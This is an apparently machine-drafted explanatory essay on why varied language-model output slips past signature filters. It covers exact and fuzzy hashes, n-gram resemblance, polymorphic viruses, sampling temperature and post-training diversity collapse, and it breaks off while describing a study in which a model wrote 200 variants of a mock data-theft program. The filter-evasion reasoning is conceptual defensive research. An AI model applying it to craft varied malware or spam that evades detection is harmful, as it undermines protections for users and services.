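# Varied AI output and the filters that match known content

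## Signatures, polymorphism and sampling

A large language model produces text or code in small pieces, choosing each piece partly at random from those that would fit. If asked twice for the same paragraph or short program, it will usually produce two versions that are alike in content but written differently. Many of the filters that protect computers and online services have trouble with this variety. Antivirus scanners, spam filters and the safety checks around chatbots often recognise harmful material by its surface features, such as its words or byte sequences, rather than by its meaning or effect. These filters may fail to find a match when the surface changes but the meaning does not.

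Antivirus engineers faced this problem in the 1990s, when virus writers made programs that changed their own appearance from copy to copy. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, concluded that traditional scanning could not practically detect them. It is still unclear whether monitors that rely on surface features have the same problem when a language model produces the varied material, and whether developers can change that through training.

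Making models repeat themselves would be a poor remedy, because legitimate users also need varied output. A writer asks for several openings to a story in order to choose between them, and ten copies of one opening are no more useful than one. Researchers who sample many candidate answers to a hard problem gain only if the candidates differ, and testers look for bugs by feeding a program inputs unlike those its programmers tried. Variety also helps a spammer who needs a thousand messages that do not look alike. This makes it dual-use, a term more often applied to technologies with both civilian and military uses. When a model picks its next word, nothing marks the choice as serving one use or the other, so a developer cannot simply turn off variety for the harmful uses.

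### What a filter stores

A signature is a stored pattern that a filter uses to recognise known content. Someone must first find a harmful file or message and record something about it. The filter then compares new items with that record. Filters differ in what they record, and this determines which new items they treat as the same as the original.

The strictest record is a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. In *Identifying almost identical files using context triggered piecewise hashing*, Kornblum (2006) singles out two properties that make these hashes valuable in computer forensics. Changing one bit of the input changes the output radically, and finding a second input with the same output is computationally infeasible. A file therefore counts as the same only if every bit is identical. A match leaves almost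 no doubt, the lookup is fast, and investigators can share lists of hashes without sharing the dangerous files.

A small change to a file can defeat a hash signature. Most Windows programs contain a line of text explaining that they cannot run in DOS mode, and Kornblum points out that replacing "in" with "on" in that line gives the file a new hash. ClamAV's *File hash signatures*, part of the manual for an open-source antivirus scanner, also warns that a hash signature stops matching as soon as one byte of the file changes, so the method suits only static malware.

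A more tolerant filter stores a fragment of the file instead of a digest of the whole, and matches any file that contains the fragment, however much the rest differs. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* describes signatures made of a fragment of the malware's bytes, with optional wildcards that stand for any byte, a gap of any length or one of several alternatives. YARA, a language in which analysts write detection rules, generalises this by letting a rule combine a set of strings with a condition, which might require two of three strings to be present. A chat service's list of forbidden phrases works on the same principle. This tolerance brings a risk of false positives, where the filter flags harmless content because the fragment is too short or too common.

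Instead of one hand-picked fragment, a filter can use all the fragments of a given length. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, characters or bytes. Broder, Glassman and colleagues, in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, used runs of words, which they called shingles, to find near-duplicates among 30 million web documents. Their procedure first strips out formatting and capital letters and then collects the distinct runs in each document. The eight words "a rose is a rose is a rose" contain five runs of four words, but only three different ones. For two documents A and B with sets of runs S(A) and S(B), the resemblance is

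r(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

or, in words, the number of runs that the documents share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Identical documents have a resemblance of 1, and documents with no run in common have a resemblance of 0. Broder and colleagues ignored runs that occurred in more than a thousand documents, because nearly all of these came from machine-made boilerplate and could make unrelated pages look alike. They also found the estimate less reliable for short documents, which contain few runs.

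### Fuzzy hashes

Fuzzy hashing is designed to combine the compactness of a hash with tolerance for small edits. According to *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), a set of definitions for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, comparing exact hashes yields a yes or a no, while approximate matching yields a score between 0 and 1.

Kornblum's program ssdeep adapts a method that Andrew Tridgell had devised for catching spam. It cuts a file into pieces at points determined by the content. It moves along the file computing a small number from the last few bytes, and whenever that number hits a preset value, it ends the current piece and begins another. If someone inserts a character, the later cutting points shift along with the text. With blocks of fixed size, replacing a character would change only one block, but inserting one near the beginning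 would shift everything after it and change every later block, a problem that Manber (1993) had already described in *Finding Similar Files in a Large File System*. Ssdeep reduces each piece to one of 64 characters, and the string of these characters is the core of the file's signature. A changed byte alters one or two characters of the string and leaves the rest alone. To compare two files, ssdeep calculates how many weighted edits would turn one string into the other and converts the result into a score from 0 to 100.

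Kornblum tried the method on the Gettysburg Address, Abraham Lincoln's 272-word speech, saved as a Word document. He changed the font and size of all the text, added two new paragraphs at the front, scattered insertions and deletions through the rest, and pasted a joke line at the end a few dozen times. He also reversed the meaning of several clauses, including the one saying that government of the people shall not perish from the earth. The edited file still matched the original, with a score of 57. The exact number should not carry much weight, because this was one file and a Word document holds formatting data as well as words. But the score measures stretches of bytes that two files share in the same order, and a speech can keep many of these even when its message is reversed.

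Other fuzzy hashes differ in what they count and in whether a higher score means more or less similarity. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) notes that a score of 100 means identical content in ssdeep, while in TLSH, a hash from the security company Trend Micro, 0 means an exact match and larger numbers mean greater difference. *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) explains that Nilsimsa, originally an anti-spam hash, condenses a text's three-character sequences into 256 bits and treats two texts as similar if many of those bits match. Several of these methods have trouble with short inputs, which include many spam and chat messages. TLSH gives no digest below 50 bytes, and Virus Bulletin's *Automatically detecting spam at the cloud level using text fingerprints* (2012) reported that ssdeep's type of hash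 came out too small to use on short texts.

Fuzzy hashing can link individual malware versions that exact hashing misses. The malware GoldMax reached VirusTotal, a service that passes files to some seventy security vendors, in September 2020 and again in June 2021 with a new hash, and fuzzy hashing linked the two versions. The gain over a large collection looks smaller. In *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques*, Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues (2025) examined VirusTotal's reports on about four million Windows program files from 2022 and 2023. SHA-256 linked 16 to 18.5 per cent of the files to others, and TLSH, a fuzzy hash, linked 17.9 to 20.7 per cent, about two percentage points more.

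The files had far more in common internally. About 80 per cent had the same list of imported functions (the outside routines a program calls) as some other file, and about 70 per cent shared some section with another file. None of these figures is a detection rate, because security vendors had labelled between 34 and 42 per cent of the files as benign, and two harmless programs may share an import list because the same tool built them. Still, most of the similarities were evidently between parts of files, which whole-file fingerprints do not compare separately.

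### Polymorphic and metamorphic code

Virus writers had exploited scanners' dependence on form from early on. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a white paper by Ször and Ferrie from the antivirus company Symantec, traces the stages. The first encrypted viruses scrambled their main body but carried a fixed unscrambling routine, which scanners could use as the signature. A polymorphic virus changes that routine from copy to copy, but its body stays constant and becomes readable in memory when the virus runs. A scanner can therefore run the suspect file in an emulator (a simulated computer) and match the body once it appears. Nachenberg called this technique generic decryption and reported that many antivirus programs were adopting it.

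Each generation of a metamorphic virus uses different instructions to do the same work, so a snapshot of memory taken at any stage would not reveal a familiar original.

The number of possible variants is a poor guide to how hard a virus is to detect. The DOS virus BadBoy shuffled its eight subroutines, giving 8! = 40,320 possible orders, but according to Ször and Ferrie, search strings were enough to detect it. Shuffling moved the subroutines without rewriting them. A detector needs only one good invariant, a part or property that stays the same across all variants, however many variants there are.

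Language models blur the old distinction between polymorphic and metamorphic code. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, use "polymorphism" for the different implementations that a model produces from one specification, but acknowledge that such programs may be closer to metamorphic code in the traditional sense. In this broader sense, polymorphism is any change of form that preserves function, so the term applies to text as well as code.

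The function of a notice is to inform people. Suppose that a library wants to announce its hours and has two drafts:

- The library opens at nine on weekdays and closes at six.
- Monday to Friday, readers can visit the library between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m.

The two drafts tell a reader the same thing about when the library closes. The first has eleven words and therefore nine three-word runs, and the second has fourteen words and twelve runs. Both contain the pair "the library", but they share no three-word run, so their resemblance, as Broder and colleagues define it, is 0 out of 21. Changing one word of the first draft, so that the library closes at five, produces a sentence that shares eight of its nine runs with the original. Together these two sentences contain ten different runs, so their resemblance is 0.8. A filter built on three-word runs would pass the accurate paraphrase as new and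 flag the sentence with the wrong closing time as a near-copy.

Manber described his own notion of similarity as "completely syntactic" and added that files with similar information in different words would not count as similar. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three levels of matching. Bytewise matching, which includes fuzzy hashing, compares raw bytes. Syntactic matching uses the structure of a file format or network packet. Semantic matching tries to get closer to what people perceive, e.g., by recognising two pictures as alike however a computer has stored them. Bytewise methods work on any data, but they assume that things which look similar to people also have similar bytes, and Breitinger and colleagues warn that this does not always hold. Semantic methods avoid this assumption but tend to take the most computing time.

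It is harder to check that two texts have the same meaning than that two programs behave the same way. An engineer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results for those inputs. Two notices can only be compared by interpreting them, and readers may differ. For example, "weekdays" and "Monday to Friday" can mean different things in a country where the working week runs from Sunday to Thursday. Any claim that a rewording preserved the meaning therefore depends on somebody's judgement, or on an automatic substitute for it.

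### How a language model samples

The variety in a model's output comes largely from the way it picks words. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

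where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all tokens j, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. T is the temperature, a positive number that the user or developer can often set. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and in the limit of zero the program always takes that one. A high temperature evens the probabilities out.

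Suppose that three words would do equally well at some point in a sentence, say "big", "large" and "sizeable", and that their scores are 2, 1 and 0. (A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but the others may have scores so low that they hardly matter.) At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, with a sum of 11.11, and the probabilities come to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Two samples agree on the word if both have the first, both have the second or both have the third. The chance of this is

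0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² ≈ 0.51

so the samples agree about half the time. If a text involves twenty independent choices of this kind, the chance that two samples agree on all of them is 0.51 multiplied by itself twenty times, which is about one in 700,000.

The chance that two samples agree throughout depends heavily on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the favourite word has a probability of 0.87, and two samples agree throughout about once in 210 pairs. At 2, the word's probability falls to 0.51, and full agreement occurs about once in 190 million pairs. Hortea and colleagues note that a higher temperature increases the variation in code from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, but that departing from the default settings also produces more code that does not work.

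A filter compares new texts with one stored text, rather than comparing random pairs. If the stored text is the likeliest one, with the most likely word in all twenty places, a fresh sample at temperature 1 matches it about once in 3,500 attempts. That is much more often than the one in 700,000 for random pairs, but still too rare to be of any use as a defence.

A filter that compares short runs of text can detect some similarity that a filter hashing the whole text would miss. Two samples agree on three given choices in a row about 13 per cent of the time, so of the eighteen such runs in a text with twenty choices, two or three will match on average. However, two or three shared runs out of more than thirty distinct runs across both samples correspond to a resemblance of only about 0.07, and a filter that acted on such a low score would also flag many unrelated texts.

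Real word choices are not independent. Each word alters the scores for the next, so after an early difference, the later words of two samples may be drawn from different options. The library's two drafts differ from the first word onward. Other dependencies make samples more alike. Many words are almost certain given the preceding ones, and a model may reproduce a famous passage word for word because the passage appeared so often in its training data. One in 700,000 is therefore not an estimate for any actual model, and the example shows only why exact matching suits copies and not fresh text. If a spammer sends one message a million times, a single record can match every copy, but it will match hardly any of the messages if a model writes each one anew. How much fresh samples differ depends on the scores, which developers change considerably after a model's initial training, usually in a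 way that makes its answers more alike.

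## What post-training removes from a model's variety

Pretraining teaches a model only to continue text. The result, called a base model, may answer a question with more questions, as a page of exercises would. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, often done with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the one that a person or another model judged better. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a simple check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

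Post-training makes a model's answers more useful but also more alike, an effect known as diversity collapse. It mainly narrows the range of meanings. A post-trained model asked for a metaphor about time will usually compare it to a river, but it may phrase the comparison differently on every attempt, so a filter that matches wording may miss the repeated idea.

### Measures of wording and meaning

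Lexical diversity is variety in wording across several outputs for the same prompt, and semantic diversity is variety in their meaning. The simplest lexical measure divides the number of different n-grams in the outputs by the total number. It penalises long texts, which reuse common words however inventive the writer is. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for length:

EAD_n = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T))

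T is the total number of n-grams, U is the number of different ones, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the average number of different items that T random draws would produce if all V items were equally likely. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 25 draws would give about 24.7 different words, and 1,000 draws would give about 632. The simple ratio would fall from 0.99 to 0.63, but EAD would be 1 in both cases.

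The library's two drafts contain 25 words, 21 of them different. With the same small vocabulary, their EAD for single words is 21 / 24.7, or 0.85. Two copies of the first draft would contain 22 words, only 10 of them different, and have an EAD of 0.46. The two drafts thus count as quite diverse under EAD, although they announce the same opening hours.

To compare meanings, researchers usually run each output through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. For K outputs with embeddings e_1 to e_K, the mean pairwise distance is

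D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

Suppose a model makes three suggestions for a free afternoon. Two recommend the same walk in different words, and the third recommends a film. In an idealised case, the cosine is 1 for the two walk suggestions and 0 for each of the other pairs, so the average is 1/3 and D is 0.67.

The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different outputs. It arranges them in a K × K table, divides every entry by K, and takes the eigenvalues λ_i of the result, which show how the outputs divide among independent directions of meaning. The score is

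VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

Identical outputs score 1, and K unrelated outputs score K. The eigenvalues for the three suggestions are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives a score of 1.89, a little below 2 because the two ideas do not occur equally often. If fifteen of sixteen outputs were identical and the other unrelated, the score would be 1.26.

### Diversity at each stage of training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) investigates which stage removes the variety. It uses Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers released a copy of the model, or checkpoint, after each stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with seven billion parameters each. One is the base model, three belong to the Think line, which reasons step by step before answering, and three belong to the Instruct line, which answers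 directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, were made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. For the Think models, the researchers scored only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table shows the change in semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

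| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Think scored 1.3, which means its sixteen answers were barely more varied than a single answer. For stories, the score fell from 6.9 effective outputs to 2.6.

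Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths of Think and Instruct to their training data. Think's fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models, whereas Instruct's used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. However, Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62 per cent, not from the base model, and it regained a median of 40 per cent of that loss. This left more variety for preference optimisation (DPO) to remove. The losses also varied widely between tasks. When Instruct predicted the output of short programs, its distance fell by 9 per cent in fine-tuning and by a further 63 per cent in DPO, but when it wrote programs for the HumanEval benchmark, the corresponding losses were 73 and 4 per cent. The researchers compared existing checkpoints and did not train new ones with only the data changed,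 so their explanation is plausible but has not been tested experimentally.

RL-Zero's 93 per cent needs similar caution, because most of these models kept their variety but improved little. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, against 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The amount of diversity they kept also varied with the kind of reward. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions retained 99 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, and models rewarded for working code retained 88 per cent.

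Karouzos and colleagues suppressed Think's reasoning to see whether it was making the answers converge. They concluded that diversity did not return, so the collapse must lie in what the model had learned. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On all three summarising tasks, the semantic distance roughly doubled without reasoning, for example from 0.09 to 0.22 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summaries also became much worse. The judge model preferred 98 per cent of those written with reasoning to the reference summaries, but only 50 per cent of those written without it, so some of the regained variety may consist of mistakes.

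### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Mistakes complicate every comparison with a base model, because wrong answers are usually more varied than right ones. There are many ways to get a sum wrong, for example. A model that stops making errors will look less diverse even if it can still produce as many correct solutions as before.

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between all sixteen outputs and between the correct ones alone. On GSM8K, the overall distance fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061. About two-thirds of the loss therefore came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from removing errors.

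The share of real narrowing depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 83 per cent for instructions with checkable constraints, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for the programming benchmark MBPP and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval. The MBPP figure is doubtful, because the average distances they list for the final models imply a share of more than 60 per cent. The base model also succeeded in fewer than a fifth of its programming attempts, which left few correct programs to compare.

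Repeated sampling helps less when a model's correct answers vary less. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but raised that of Think, which started much higher, by only 0.4 points. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct at the first attempt (88 against 81 per cent) but fewer after sixteen attempts (96 against 98). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate or no better, because that answer was often the misconception.

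Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only variety among acceptable outputs has practical value. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 open-ended programming tasks, each specifying the form of the input but not what the program should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results on all of those inputs. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts. If six of ten programs are valid and those six show four different behaviours, the score is 0.4.

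By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning. Their valid programs were less varied, but they wrote so many more valid programs that the total number of different behaviours rose. Shypula and colleagues found the same for 100 story prompts, using a language model to judge quality and similarity. Their result is compatible with the losses in Olmo 3. A user who needs usable ideas may get more of them from the post-trained model, even though the base model's raw output covers a wider range.

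### What reinforcement learning aims for

A formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning explains part of the collapse. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of the stage. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to an output y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it, training tries to maximise

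E[R(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second measures how far the two distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. At the best distribution, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. This requires R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) to be the same for every output, and solving for π gives

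π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

The odds between two outputs a and b are then their odds in the reference model multiplied by exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to show why diversity disappears even when training works perfectly, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If β is 0.1 and a scores one point more than b, even odds in the reference model become exp(10) to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. If β is 0.001, a 0.01-point difference has the same effect.

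Two outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 to two wordings of the right answer, and 0.7 to a wrong answer. Both wordings earn a reward of 1, and the wrong answer earns 0. With β at 0.1, the probabilities after ideal training are about 0.6666, 0.3333 and 0.0001, and the first wording is still exactly twice as likely as the second.

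Because the odds are unchanged, a correct but unusual solution that the reference model produces a thousand times less often than the standard one remains a thousand times rarer, even if the penalty is weakened. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that common settings, such as a small β and equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to set a target with most of the probability in one region. They also argue that a popular remedy, reversing the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty, produces a different target in reinforcement learning that may be just as concentrated, although many researchers expect it to preserve more of the original range.

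*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse more to the reward term. It argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. On either account, collapse follows from the objective that developers chose, so better optimisation would not prevent it.

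The formula implies that varied wording can survive as long as the reward does not depend on wording. A test that checks only the final number in a mathematical answer meets this condition. A reward learned from people's preferences may not, because people may like a certain tone or layout. With β at 0.1, even a preference worth 0.3 points multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 20. The formula also describes an ideal case, which Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage did not match because it used no KL penalty. Its objective therefore does not favour any particular division of probability among equally rewarded answers, and the outcome depends on the starting point and the course of training.

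### The dispute over where collapse begins

Think had lost most of its semantic diversity before the reinforcement learning stage, so that stage cannot fully explain the loss. Researchers disagree about whether the fine-tuning data, preference optimisation or the base model is responsible.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety to the fine-tuning data. They asked base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes. They then calculated the entropy of the labels, which is zero if all stories get the same label and grows as the labels spread more evenly. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but this trend mostly reversed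 after post-training. The larger models' uniformity therefore cannot be due to a lack of knowledge.

In their training runs, Springer and colleagues found that diversity fell as the model fitted the fine-tuning data more closely and as they added more examples. They explain this by distinguishing what a response is about from how it treats its subject. Developers want fine-tuning to improve the treatment, but the model also copies the narrow range of subjects in the examples. Larger models can fit the examples more closely, so they copy this range more faithfully. Because the researchers varied the amount of data themselves, their evidence is more direct than the comparison of Think and Instruct.

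Preference optimisation adds to the loss in some models. In Olmo 3's Instruct line, DPO removed 23 per cent of the base model's diversity. The reward formula helps explain this, since DPO aims at the same optimum without training a separate reward model. But the effect of DPO depends on how much diversity earlier stages have left. In the Think line it removed only 4 per cent, and diversity rose slightly on three mathematics and programming tasks.

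Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the problem to an earlier stage of training. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from four models in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families. Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, with average cosine similarities between 0.71 and 0.81, and later stages raised these to between 0.81 and 0.84. The questions that had the most uniform answers after one stage mostly had the most uniform answers after the next. Most of the later increase came from DPO, which added about 0.03 in the Olmo models but about 0.09 in the Tülu models, so the effect of preference optimisation also varies between model families.

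To test whether fine-tuning creates the convergence, Fortier and colleagues trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they later tested (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The model learned the format but still developed a favourite image for most of the topics, such as a river for time. The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When that metaphor used the model's favourite image, the image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of new answers, compared with 1 to 12 per cent when it used the sixth most common image. The model did not adopt any of the food metaphors, which compared time to a sandwich and hope to ice cream.

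Base models showed similar patterns without fine-tuning. Their answers varied widely when the prompt only introduced a metaphor, but when it began with a friendly phrase typical of an assistant, Llama compared time to a river in 87 per cent of cases, and the Olmo 3 base model compared it to a thief in 85 per cent. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies patterns from pretraining but does not introduce them.

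The word "introduce" is too strong for their data, because the sandwich did take hold after five to seven copies of the example. Their experiments also covered only five topics and used a very small fine-tuning set. A base model can evidently give a narrow or wide range of answers depending on the prompt. Llama chose a river 82 per cent of the time when the prompt included three well-known metaphors as examples, but 27 per cent of the time when it included three less conventional ones. Pretraining may determine which answers can become favourites, while the fine-tuning data determine how often the model gives them. This would explain both why the food metaphors failed and why Springer and colleagues found less diversity with more data, although nobody has tested the two explanations together.

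Some narrowing happens within each output, whatever the training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) measured a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each point in a text, and found that it shrank as outputs grew longer in both base and aligned models. Replacing the model's earlier words with random ones raised the branching factor, which then fell again as the model continued its own text. Alignment also concentrated probability sharply near the beginning, so samples with similar openings may continue in similar ways.

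### Asking for a different answer

A narrow default would matter less if users could get more variety by asking for it. Springer and colleagues had models brainstorm first or write several different stories in one conversation. Variety increased, especially with the second method, but neither method restored it to the base model's level.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, examined requests for a specific point of view. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six differences, they trained separate copies of a model towards each side, then asked new questions either neutrally or with an instruction to answer from one side. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from human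 feedback, which uses a reward learned from preferences, to Llama 3.1.

As expected, the models soon defaulted to the side they were trained on. More surprisingly, they also became worse at following instructions to take the other side, which they had done well before training. Dierking and colleagues call this ability in-context steerability. All three methods reduced it, even on topics absent from the training data, and the loss grew with more training and with a weaker penalty for diverging from the base model. When answering in their own words, the models could still argue for the other side later into training, but this ability also declined as training continued.

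A model may fail to take the requested side because it no longer recognises which answer matches that side, or because it recognises the answer but does not give it. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues asked the models only to identify the matching answer. In most cases where a model failed to take the requested side, it also failed to identify the matching answer. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the steerability and left the default largely unchanged. At least in these experiments, then, a model could have a strong default and still be steerable. The experiments used deliberately one-sided training and do not show how much steerability commercial models have lost.

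### Variety of wording

Post-training can make a model's wording more varied while making its meaning less varied. On creative writing, semantic distance fell from 0.54 in Olmo 3's base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Instruct's figures were almost the same. Across the 15 tasks, the final models of both lines had a higher EAD than the base model on ten and a lower one on five: two mathematics tasks, two programming tasks and one summarising task. Karouzos and colleagues describe this as varied vocabulary and phrasing for semantically identical content. "Identical" is too strong for stories, since samples still showed more contradiction than agreement on a separate measure of logical relations.

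Part of the rise comes from the base model repeating itself. Base models often do this at low temperatures, and EAD counts repeats within one story as well as between stories. The researchers sampled all models at 0.6 for comparability, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. At 1, its EAD for stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23, which closes about a fifth of the gap to Think. Averaged over all tasks, its EAD rose from 0.42 to 0.51, more than halfway to the final models' 0.58. This comparison favours the base model, because the post-trained models stayed at 0.6 and would probably vary more at 1 too. Still, it is safer to conclude that post-training preserves much of the variety in wording, and that the large increase for stories partly reflects the base model's repetitive text.

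The stages affect wording differently. Reinforcement learning reduced EAD on all 15 tasks in the Instruct line and on 12 in the Think line, while Think's semantic diversity recovered slightly. The reductions in EAD averaged only 0.02 to 0.03, so they did not undo the earlier increases. Fortier and colleagues also found more shared phrases after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning in all four of their models, but they did not correct for answer length or compare the answers with a base model's.

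Shypula and colleagues associate preference tuning with less variety in the text and structure of code but more variety in the wording of creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs by breaking each one into small pieces of syntax and calculating the share of pieces that two programs did not have in common. On MBPP, this share fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 in the base model, hardly changed in Instruct, and 0.53 in Think. Independent solutions by the post-trained models still differed in more than half of their pieces.

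None of these researchers measured filter evasion, and nobody can infer a filter's success rate from an average diversity score, because one recurring phrase may be enough for a match. When Fortier and colleagues asked for instrumental songs to suit a rainy night, four of the six sample answers from Olmo 3 models contained the phrase "beautifully capture the mood of a rainy night", although they mostly recommended different music. The phrase partly echoes the question. A filter that stored it would catch many answers to that question, but it would also flag people who used the same stock phrase to write about music.

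## Malware signatures and model-written code

Until about 1990, antivirus engineers could identify most viruses by a single run of bytes that every copy contained, provided the run was long enough not to turn up in harmless files by chance. A given pair of bytes appears by chance at one position in 65,536, so a file of 100,000 random bytes has about a 78 per cent chance of containing it. For a run of sixteen bytes, the chance is practically zero. Real files are not random, but engineers still needed a fairly long stretch that never changed.

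In 1990 the American programmer Mark Washburn wrote 1260, usually regarded as the first polymorphic virus, to show antivirus developers that search strings could fail. Its decryption routine changed from copy to copy, so scanners had no usable fixed sequence of bytes to search for. Mutation engines soon gave the same ability to people who could not have programmed it themselves. A Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine in 1991 and 1992 as a component for other people's viruses. A Dutch group called Trident produced another. In Britain, Christopher Pile wrote a third and used it in two viruses, for which a court sentenced him to eighteen months in prison in 1995.

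Antivirus firms could no longer rely on one fixed pattern per virus. They also needed to catch every copy, because a scanner that finds 99 per cent of a thousand infected files misses ten, and any of those ten can restart the infection. Firms at first wrote a separate detection routine for each difficult virus, which was slow, and later adopted emulation, which exposes the constant body. Each engine built its decryption routines in a characteristic way, which helped defenders. A scanner that recognised the Mutation Engine's output could recognise any virus that used the engine, including viruses written later.

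### What researchers expected of language models

A polymorphic virus carried the engine that varied its code, so analysts could take the engine apart to see what it could produce. Nobody can do this with a language model, which has no list of possible outputs and usually runs on a company's servers.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, predicted that models would change the economics of cybercrime. They start from a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal:

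value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the attack

Malware is expensive to develop, so criminals usually spread the cost by using one program against as many people as possible and treating them all alike. Carlini and colleagues expected models to make it affordable to adapt an attack to each device "while avoiding detection from traditional tools".

Signatures depend on the same reuse, because a record made from one victim's copy protects other victims only if their copies resemble it.

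Carlini and colleagues supported the first half of their forecast with an experiment on half a million Enron emails. Language models found more than 600 passwords, and over 95 per cent of the items they flagged were genuine. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70 per cent of the items it flagged were genuine. This shows that a model can work out what is valuable in a particular person's data. The experiment did not include a scanner, so it does not support the remark about avoiding detection.

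### Two hundred versions of one program

Hortea and colleagues measured the variety directly by having Claude Opus 4.6 write the same program 200 times in Lua, a small scripting language. The program imitated data theft. Three of its parts found files, encrypted them, and sent them to another computer, and a fourth joined those parts together. For 100 versions, the researchers specified only what the program should do, and for the other 100 they also asked for something different from the earlier versions. They kept only programs that worked, and ran them in isolation on dummy files.

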